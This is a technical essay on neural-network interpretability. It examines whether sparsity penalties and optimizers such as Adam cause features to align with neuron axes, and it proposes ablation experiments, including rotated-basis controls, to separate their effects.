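Lecomte and colleagues studied a model in which L1 is the only thing that singles out the neuron axes. *Incidental polysemanticity*, their preliminary report, describes an autoencoder with $n$ features and $m \geq n$ hidden neurons that computes

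$$\text{ReLU}(W W^\top x).$$

Row $W_i$ of $W$ is the hidden vector for feature $i$. The hidden layer is linear, and rotating it changes $W$ to $WQ$, which leaves $WW^\top$ and therefore the task loss unchanged. The analysis also assumes that training follows the plain gradient rather than Adam's updates. Because the network uses $W$ to both encode and decode, it can't shrink the encoding to lower the L1 penalty without also shrinking the output.

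Every training input contains a single feature, which makes the loss

$$\mathcal L = \sum_i \Big[(1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \text{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j)^2 + \lambda \|W_i\|_1\Big].$$

The first term favours hidden vectors of length 1, and the second penalizes overlap between features. If we ignore the overlap and a constant factor, each nonzero weight changes at the rate

$$\frac{d|W_{ik}|}{dt} = (1 - \|W_i\|^2)\,|W_{ik}| - \lambda .$$

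The growth term is proportional to the weight, but the penalty subtracts the same amount from every weight. Weights larger than $\lambda/(1 - \|W_i\|^2)$ grow, and smaller ones shrink. As small weights vanish, the length of $W_i$ approaches 1 and the threshold rises, eliminating more weights until only one is left. The number of nonzero weights falls roughly as $1/(\lambda t)^2$ and reaches one at a time of order $1/\lambda$. A weaker penalty therefore gives the same alignment if training lasts long enough, but it may seem to have no effect in a short run.

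In the experiments, all weights ended at 0 or close to 1 or −1, so every feature lay on a neuron axis, but some features shared a neuron. A feature usually ends up on the neuron where its starting weight is largest, and this may be the same neuron for two features. If their weights on that neuron have the same sign, the features interfere and at least one has to move off it. If the signs are opposite, one feature drives the neuron to 1 and the other to −1, and the final ReLU removes the interference, so both can stay.

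There are about $n^2/2$ pairs of features. Each pair starts on the same neuron with probability $1/m$, and half of these pairs have opposite signs, so the expected number of shared neurons is about

$$\frac{n^2}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{m} \cdot \frac{1}{2} = \frac{n^2}{4m} .$$

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 neurons and four in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained models across this range and found the formula fairly accurate. The expected number of shared neurons falls below one only when the layer has more than 16,000 neurons.

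L1 can thus produce perfect basis alignment and still leave polysemantic neurons, so a researcher who finds such neurons in an L1-trained layer can't conclude that the penalty failed to align the features. A 2026 review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, makes the related point that one can't tell from polysemantic responses why features share a neuron. The selectivity score from Jermyn and colleagues counts only positive responses, so it would give a perfect score to a polysemantic neuron that outputs 1 for one feature and −1 for another. In a layer whose activations can be negative, the score should use absolute values.

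The main limitation is that features never occur together in the training data, which is the extreme case of the small $p$ in the two-feature example, where L1 most strongly favours the axes. Lecomte and colleagues agreed with a commenter that the amount of polysemanticity is sensitive to this assumption. They also note that L1 on activations is uncommon and isn't the main cause of privileged bases in modern networks. According to the abstract of their workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, noise in the neurons can produce the same kind of sharing, so even this effect is not specific to L1.

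### Sparse activations in language models

Anthropic's softmax linear units (2022) build a sparsity pressure into a transformer's activation function. The function multiplies each entry $z_i$ of the hidden layer by its softmax weight:

$$h_i = z_i\,\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

The vectors $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(2, 2, 2, 2)$ both have length 4. The function turns the first into a vector of length about 3.8 and the second into one of length 1, so a feature keeps much more of its size if it occupies a single neuron. Jermyn and colleagues cite this work as a demonstration that architecture can affect monosemanticity, but they got no clear results when they tried the function in their own toy networks. A model that uses the function also differs from a standard transformer in both the sparsity pressure and the shape of the nonlinearity. The results of Abedsoltan and colleagues suggest that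 the change in shape would affect alignment on its own.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models at OpenAI that combine top-k activations with a much stronger constraint on the weights. The models resemble GPT-2, mostly with eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels, and were trained on Python code. After every optimizer step, training keeps only the largest entries of each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps falls gradually during the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations by magnitude in most places inside the layers.

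Sparse weights favor the stored axes in a different way than sparse activations do. A neuron needs one nonzero weight to read a feature that lies on one residual channel and ten to read a feature spread over ten channels. Rotating the residual stream would make nearly all the zero weights nonzero. Shrinking the weights doesn't avoid the constraint, since the procedure only compares their sizes.

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could do it with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with a similar training loss. The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One of its neurons detects an opening quote,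 and another distinguishes single from double quotes.

Circuit size is an indirect measure of alignment because every node is a single coordinate, so a circuit grows when a feature is spread over many coordinates but also when the algorithm is more complicated. The sparse models are also not perfectly aligned. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, the opening bracket writes to three residual channels, which the next step adds together. Only some of the nodes that Gao and colleagues checked had a single meaning across the whole training distribution, and harder tasks involved more concepts spread over several nodes.

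A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, unlike the weights of dense models. Its tests include a sparse and a dense model trained on the same collection of simple stories, a closer comparison than one with an unrelated dense model. But it too concerns sparse weights, so it provides little evidence about the effect of constraining activations.

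The best evidence about the activation constraint is an experiment by Gao and colleagues that varied its strength while holding the number of nonzero weights and the total size constant. A moderate constraint improved the trade-off between training loss and circuit size, and a stronger one made it worse. They also report that with sparse weights, more activations can be nonzero before features become polysemantic. Top-k therefore seems to help somewhat, but the sparse weights probably account for much of the alignment in these models. Sparse weights may also make activations sparser, since the kurtosis of the residual stream rose as the weights became sparser, though outlier channels could also explain that rise.

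Several other causes act on the same axes in these models:

- The optimizer is AdamW. Its constant $\epsilon$ is 0.1, ten million times the usual value, which should bring it closer to gradient descent with momentum, but how close depends on the size of the gradients.
- The normalization is RMSNorm with learned gains. Gao and colleagues chose it over LayerNorm so that zero would have a special meaning in the residual stream.
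- The hidden neurons use GELU, which already privileges their axes.
- A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, and matching the two on loss leaves them different in size. Jermyn and colleagues found that extra width alone produces more monosemantic neurons.

Comparison with the dense baseline shows that the full recipe makes circuits smaller, but not how much sparse weights, top-k activations and model size each contribute. The activation sweep separates these effects better because it changes one constraint at a time. Both comparisons measure circuit size, though, rather than whether each feature has its own neuron.

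## Which ablations show that a sparsity penalty caused the alignment?

Showing that a sparsity penalty caused neuron alignment requires at least four kinds of training run, with and without the penalty under both Adam and an optimizer that does not depend on the basis in which the weights are stored. The penalty also has side effects, such as smaller activations, that need their own controls. The most direct test would apply the penalty in a rotated basis and check whether the features align with that basis. A literature search found no published example of this test.

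### Four kinds of training run

The table uses invented scores to show how to read the basic comparison. Scores range from 0 to 1, and randomly rotated activations score 0.10.

| Optimizer | No penalty | L1 penalty | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Rotation-equivariant | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Effect of Adam | 0.20 | 0.23 | interaction: 0.03 |

The penalty raises alignment by 0.25 with Adam and by 0.22 without Adam. The 0.03 difference is the interaction, the extra alignment that appears only when the penalty and Adam are used together.

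The run with Adam and L1 exceeds the rotation baseline by 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45. Adam alone accounts for 0.20 of that difference, the penalty alone for 0.22, and their interaction for 0.03. A researcher who had only this run and the baseline could wrongly credit the penalty with the full 0.45.

If someone added L1 to an ordinary language model and checked only the rotation baseline, they would count the model's existing advantage over a random rotation as an effect of L1. When de Varda and colleagues matched single coordinates to five sets of linguistic features, the stored basis beat a random rotation in 9 to 12 of their 12 models, depending on the feature set. The average advantage in correlation ranged from 0.018 to 0.054.

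In the invented example, the equivariant run without a penalty scores no higher than a random rotation, which is plausible for a residual stream whose normalization has a single gain. Hidden neurons would score higher than a random rotation even without a penalty, because the activation function already favours their axes. Using the rotation as the baseline for them would therefore attribute the activation function's effect to the penalty as well.

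Small interactions are hard to measure. Suppose the scores vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03, and each of the four combinations has five runs. The standard error is then about 0.019 for the penalty's effect under one optimizer and 0.027 for the interaction. The penalty's effect would be clear, but an interaction of 0.03 could easily be noise. Reducing the interaction's standard error to 0.015 would take 16 seeds per combination. Measuring more neurons in the same run doesn't replace running more seeds, because those neurons share one initialization and training history.

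The size of an interaction also depends on whether effects are measured as differences or ratios. In the example, the penalty multiplies alignment by 1.8 with Adam and by 3.2 without it, but adds almost the same amount in both cases. Researchers should therefore choose between the two measures before they see the results.

Some real interactions are large on either scale. In *From Attention to Activation*, per-channel gains raised kurtosis by 90 under Adam but by 378 under OrthoAdam, which keeps Adam's statistics in random bases. An experiment with Adam alone would have greatly underestimated how much the gains can raise kurtosis.

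### Why a weak penalty can act strongly under Adam

The penalty's effect can depend on the optimizer because Adam rescales the penalty's gradient. Consider a weight that receives no gradient from the task and a constant gradient $\lambda$ from the penalty. Adam's average gradient is $\lambda$ and its average squared gradient is $\lambda^2$, so each step has size

$$\eta\,\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \epsilon} .$$

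If $\epsilon$ is negligible compared with $\lambda$, Adam's step is $\eta$, regardless of the penalty's strength. Gradient descent takes a step of $\eta\lambda$. The table gives both steps in units of the learning rate, with Adam's usual $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$.

| Penalty gradient $\lambda$ | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.000001 | 0.99 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 0.00000001 | 0.50 |
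| $10^{-10}$ | 0.0000000001 | 0.01 |

Weakening the penalty from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-6}$ slows gradient descent a thousandfold but slows Adam by only 1%.

Most weights also receive a fluctuating gradient from the task. If that gradient averages zero and has standard deviation $s$, the penalty moves the weight by roughly $\eta\lambda/\sqrt{s^2+\lambda^2}$ per step under Adam. With $\lambda = 10^{-3}$, that movement is 1% of the learning rate when $s = 0.1$ and 99.5% when $s = 10^{-4}$. Gradient descent would move both weights at the same average speed. Adam therefore makes the penalty strongest, relative to the learning rate, on weights whose task gradients fluctuate least.

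The bias of a little-used ReLU neuron is a likely example. The gradient of an L1 penalty with respect to that bias is $\lambda$ times the share of inputs on which the neuron fires. If later layers hardly use the neuron, little opposes this gradient, and Adam lowers the bias in steps close to the full learning rate until the neuron rarely fires. In the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, negative biases made neurons selective. So a very small L1 penalty might increase alignment under Adam but have no visible effect under gradient descent.

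That argument is theoretical, but a similar interaction occurs in image networks with an L2 penalty. *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compares Adam with SGD and finds that L2 has a disproportionately strong effect under Adam. In one layer, the learned biases were negative under Adam, while some were positive under SGD. *Implicit Filter Sparsification In Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that sparsity was much higher with adaptive optimizers and disappeared without regularization, so the pattern depends on both the optimizer and the penalty.

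Adaptive optimizers also produced more sparsity when L2 was part of the loss than when weight decay shrank the weights in a separate step. This suggests a control for L1 that computes Adam's averages from the task gradient only and subtracts a multiple of the penalty gradient separately, as AdamW does for weight decay. If the interaction disappears, Adam's rescaling of the penalty probably caused it.

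### Choosing an optimizer to compare with Adam

SGD is the simplest equivariant optimizer, but it may not reach the same loss even in a much longer run. SGD without momentum failed to do so in *From Attention to Activation*.

Muon usually trains well, but it differs from Adam in more than its treatment of coordinates. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, trained two 561-million-parameter language models to similar ability, one with each optimizer. The Muon model's attention weights had notably higher stable rank, meaning their singular values were more even. A difference in alignment between two such models might come from this difference in singular values rather than from how the optimizers treat coordinates.

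Qu and colleagues also note that developers typically pair Muon with Adam, which trains the embeddings and biases. *MUON+* (2026) uses AdamW for the embeddings, the output matrix, the normalization layers and the positional encodings. Embeddings write directly into the residual stream, so Adam can still bias it toward the stored axes in a model described as trained with Muon. Park and colleagues combined Muon with a learned embedding projection, which redistributes activation magnitudes.

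Scalar-Adam, which uses one average of squared gradients for all weights, is closer to Adam. Singh also tested Adam-$p$, a family of optimizers in which $p$ controls how much step sizes differ between coordinates. Lowering $p$ to zero turns Adam into scalar-Adam, and this gradually reduced the error in Singh's matrix-recovery task. A similar sweep that measured an alignment score would provide better evidence than comparing two optimizers.

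Another option is to keep Adam's separate step sizes but rotate its statistics, as OrthoAdam does, although this method is not equivariant. Rotating all the weights of a 125-million-parameter model at once would require a matrix with 125 million rows and columns. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) avoids this by shuffling the weights, arranging them in a three-dimensional array, rotating along each side and repeating the process. Adam performed significantly worse on the rotated problem, so this comparison also requires matching the loss.

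For one layer of width $d$, a $d \times d$ rotation is enough, but it has to mix the coordinates under study. Rotating only among the weights that feed one coordinate doesn't do this. Rounding errors can also interfere. Maes and colleagues applied their rotations in single precision and avoided FlashAttention, a fast attention algorithm that can increase numerical errors.

An adaptation of Singh's twin experiment can check whether an optimizer setup is equivariant. The experimenter copies the network, rotates the copy's residual stream, trains both networks for a few steps on the same data and compares their outputs. If the setup is equivariant, the outputs should agree up to rounding error. If Adam still trained the embeddings, or the networks still had per-channel gains, the outputs would soon diverge.

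### Adding normalization to the design

Per-channel gains act on the stored axes even under an equivariant optimizer, so a full design also compares per-channel gains, a single gain and no normalization. Combining these three settings with two optimizers and the penalty on or off gives 12 configurations, or 60 runs with five seeds per configuration.

The single-gain setting gives the cleanest estimate of the penalty's effect, while the per-channel setting tests whether the result holds in an ordinary model. Removing normalization is harder because the model must still train well. He et al. managed this only by also changing the attention scores and scaling down each layer's contribution.

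The gains give the penalty a second way to affect individual channels. If the penalty applies to the normalized vector after the gains, its gradient with respect to a positive $\gamma_i$ is $\lambda$ times the average absolute value of channel $i$ before the gain. Where the task gradient is weak, Adam can therefore lower the gain by nearly the full learning rate at each step, even if $\lambda$ is small.

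Other training settings should stay fixed because they can matter as much as the factors being tested. In He and colleagues' 125-million-parameter Pre-LN model, removing dropout raised channel-RMS kurtosis from 25.6 to 46.7, and a higher learning rate then raised it to 61.4. Dropout sets random coordinates to zero during training, so it also acts on the stored axes.

### Controls for side effects of the penalty

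An L1 penalty makes activations smaller as well as sparser. To separate the two effects, the experimenter can replace it with an L2 penalty on the same activations, tuning the penalty's strength until the activations have the same root-mean-square size as in the L1 run. An L2 penalty doesn't favour any basis by itself. If it raises alignment as much as L1 does, the result is no evidence that sparsity matters.

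The opposite problem occurs when the network lowers its L1 penalty by shrinking its activations and never becomes sparse. A penalty that ignores scale prevents this. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses a measure called Hoyer density. For one unit's activations $z$ on $n$ samples, it is

$$\frac{\|z\|_1 / \|z\|_2 - 1}{\sqrt{n} - 1} .$$

Hoyer density is 0 if the unit is active on a single sample and 1 if it is equally large on all samples. In the earlier example sets, a unit from the sparse code in set B would score about 0.06, while the constant outlier in set A would score almost 1. The paper subtracts a learned offset from each unit before computing this score, which could remove that constant.

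Testing several penalty strengths, or several values of $k$, shows whether alignment changes with the amount of sparsity pressure. Under Adam, finding no change does not rule out an effect, because even the weakest penalty tested may move some weights as fast as the strongest.

L1 and top-k need separate runs because their effects can differ greatly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies networks that re-express a language model's activations as combinations of a few learned features. With top-k alone, networks trained from different seeds shared only 6.4% of their 50 most important features. Adding an L1 penalty raised this to 94.9%. The proposed explanation is that top-k does not penalize the size of activations, so several representations of the data's dominant direction can be equally good. Agreement between seeds is not neuron alignment, but the result is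 a reason not to treat the two constraints as interchangeable.

The experimenter should also apply top-k to the unconstrained model after training. Suppose a neuron responds with strength 1 to one feature and 0.2 to each of five others, giving it a selectivity score of 0.5. If other neurons respond more strongly to those five features, top-k may remove the weak responses and raise the score to 1 without any change in the weights. Only improvement beyond this gain should be attributed to training with top-k.

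All comparisons should use models with the same task loss, excluding the penalty term. Plotting alignment against task loss for each configuration is better than comparing runs after equal numbers of steps, because both the penalty and the optimizer can change training speed. Each optimizer also needs its own learning rate search, and the rule for choosing a rate can affect the result. In Singh's experiments, all nine optimizers fell into the predicted groups when each used the learning rate that gave its most accurate solution, but Muon fell outside its predicted group when the rate was chosen for fitting the data fastest.

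The experimenter should also compute the scores with outlier channels and massive activations excluded. De Varda and colleagues excluded the first token of each sentence, and often the last, because their huge activations inflated the results. The experimenter should choose the exclusion rule in advance and drop the same number of channels in every configuration.

Outliers should be excluded only from the score, because removing one from the running network changes how strongly RMSNorm shrinks the other channels. Qiu and colleagues attribute this rescaling function to outliers.

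Finally, it helps to know how much alignment is possible. De Varda and colleagues searched for the rotation that best aligned the coordinates with their features, and found that one rotation fitted to all 16 feature tasks did as well as a separate rotation for each. If the best rotation in the invented example scored 0.58, the run with Adam and L1, at 0.55, would have little room to improve, which could hide a larger interaction.

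### Moving the penalty to another basis

In the decoupled-basis experiment, the penalty and Adam act in different, known bases. For a layer's activation vector $h$ and a fixed random rotation $Q$, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\|Qh\|_1 .$$

The penalty now favours features that lie along the rows of $Q$. In the two-feature linear layer from the previous section, with each feature present 10% of the time and $Q$ a rotation by 45 degrees, the expected penalty is 0.27 for features on the neuron axes and 0.20 for features on the diagonals. With the ordinary penalty, these values are swapped.

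Adam works in a third basis, set by another random rotation $R$. Before each update, the experimenter replaces the gradient $G_{\text{out}}$ of $W_{\text{out}}$ with $R\,G_{\text{out}}$ and the gradient $G_{\text{in}}$ of $W_{\text{in}}$ with $G_{\text{in}}R^\top$. Adam computes its steps from these rotated gradients, and the experimenter rotates the steps back. Every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream must use the same $R$, as in Elhage and colleagues' shared-rotation model. With OrthoAdam's separate rotations, Adam would have no single basis for the features to align with. If the initial weights are Gaussian and normalization uses a single gain, nothing in this design should favour the stored axes.

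After training, the experimenter measures alignment with the rows of $Q$, the rows of $R$, the stored axes and, as a baseline, a fourth random basis. These bases are easy to tell apart because, in a layer with 1,024 coordinates, a feature that lies exactly on a row of $Q$ typically has an overlap of at most about 0.1 with any row of $R$.

Kurtosis is a poor measure of alignment in this experiment. The penalty directly pushes $Qh$ to be sparse, so high kurtosis in that basis may show only that the optimizer reduced the penalty. With synthetic data, the experimenter can instead compute the selectivity of each coordinate of $Qh$.

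For language models, de Varda and colleagues offer a partial substitute. They standardized each coordinate, fitted a linear regression to predict labels such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and computed the kurtosis of the regression weights. A high value means the prediction relies mostly on a few coordinates, and standardizing reduces the influence of outlier channels. In all 12 models, the stored basis already gave more concentrated weights than random rotations, so this score also needs to be compared with the score from an unpenalized run.

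The experiment is easy to interpret in a linear layer or the residual stream, where the surrounding matrices can absorb any rotation and the task therefore favours neither $Q$ nor $R$. With an equivariant optimizer, rotating the penalty rotates the whole training problem, so alignment with $Q$ should equal the alignment with the stored axes in an ordinary L1 run. In the invented example, alignment with $Q$ should be 0.32 and alignment with the stored axes only 0.10. A different result would suggest a coding error or another operation that depends on the axes.

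Such a prediction does not follow from symmetry when Adam and the L1 penalty use different bases. If alignment with $Q$ is 0.55 when they share a basis but lower when they do not, the difference shows how much alignment depends on both acting along the same axes.

Shrinking the residual stream can lower the sparsity penalty without making the stream sparser. The experimenter can prevent this by applying the penalty to the normalized vector with the gain fixed at 1, which keeps the vector's length fixed.

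The closest published experiments rotate components other than the sparsity penalty. Elhage et al. and the OrthoAdam study rotated Adam's basis, and Bird rotated the activation function in networks trained without regularization.

### Hidden neurons behind a ReLU

The rotated penalty is much harder to interpret behind a ReLU, which favours the stored axes. If features stay on those axes, the penalty may have a weaker effect than the ReLU.

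The hidden layer may also be unable to produce the alignment that the rotated penalty favours. $Qh$ has a single nonzero entry only if $h$ is a multiple of one row of $Q$. A typical row has both positive and negative entries, but ReLU outputs cannot be negative. For two neurons and a 45-degree rotation, the rows are $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. The hidden layer can produce the first direction but not the second, so two features cannot each align with a different row.

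A better ablation leaves ReLU and an ordinary L1 penalty in the stored basis and runs Adam in a rotated one. For hidden neurons, this means rotating the rows of $W_{\text{in}}$'s gradient and the columns of $W_{\text{out}}$'s gradient with the same matrix. The difference between runs with and without the penalty then measures what L1 adds to the effect of ReLU when Adam works on other axes, but not what L1 would do without an activation function.

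An experimenter could give all three causes separate bases by using Bird's form of tanh, which produces values of both signs and can act along chosen directions. Adding a linear layer and applying the rotated penalty there could also work. Both options change the architecture, so their results may not carry over to a standard MLP.

### What each result supports

The table's conclusions require matched task loss, several seeds, and differences larger than the variation between runs. They apply only to the layers, architectures and penalty strengths tested.

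| Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Alignment exceeds the random-rotation baseline, but there is no unpenalized run | Something favours these axes; the penalty earns no credit yet |
| Alignment is the same with and without the penalty | The penalty had no detectable effect at this strength |
| The penalty raises alignment by similar amounts under Adam and an equivariant optimizer | The penalty increases alignment and does not need Adam to do so |
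| The penalty raises alignment only under Adam | The combination is responsible; applying the penalty outside Adam's update tests whether rescaling explains it |
| The penalty raises alignment only with per-channel gains | The effect depends on the gains and may not occur with other normalization |
| L2 at matched activation size gives the same increase | The result is no evidence for a specific effect of sparsity |
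| Applying top-k only after training gives the same score | Training with top-k added no detectable alignment |
| The increase disappears without outlier channels or massive activations | The penalty changed extreme activations; there is no evidence that it aligned other features |
| Features follow $Q$ in a linear or residual layer | The penalty can determine the axes there |
| Features follow $R$ | Adam determined the axes; an unpenalized run can show whether the penalty strengthened the alignment |
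| Features partly follow both $Q$ and $R$ | Both influence the axes; varying the penalty strength shows how the balance changes |
| Features follow neither basis | Neither the penalty nor Adam aligned the features measurably |

### A cheaper minimum set

Researchers who cannot retrain large models can run the main comparisons on a small network with synthetic features, a linear layer and a single normalization gain. Six configurations are enough to start:

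1. Adam without a penalty.
2. Adam with L1.
3. Scalar-Adam without a penalty.
4. Scalar-Adam with L1.
5. Adam with L2 at matched activation size.
6. Adam in the stored basis with a rotated L1 penalty.

With three seeds each, the six configurations take 18 runs. That is enough to detect large effects of the penalty and the optimizer, but probably not a small interaction between them. The last configuration doesn't require any change to Adam, because rotating the penalty already makes it favor a different basis from the one Adam favors.

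Image classification is another option, because SGD can often match Adam's loss there. He et al. trained an MLP on an image classification task where SGD and Adam converged at similar speeds, and SGD still produced smaller outliers than Adam.

Fine-tuning takes less compute than training a large model from scratch, but the pretrained weights may already contain alignment from earlier training. Switching optimizers at this stage can also worsen the results. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned their two models on Wikipedia text and divided the new perplexity by the old one, so lower is better. The Muon-trained model reached 0.716 with Muon and 0.739 with Adam, while the Adam-trained model reached 0.710 with Adam and 0.719 with Muon. The best learning rate was also lower after a switch.

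A safer design is to fine-tune the same checkpoint with and without the penalty, using the original optimizer both times. The difference between the two runs shows how the penalty changes an existing model, but the penalty might have had a different effect if applied from the start of training. If researchers can only measure a model, the strongest conclusion they can draw is the one in the first row of the table.
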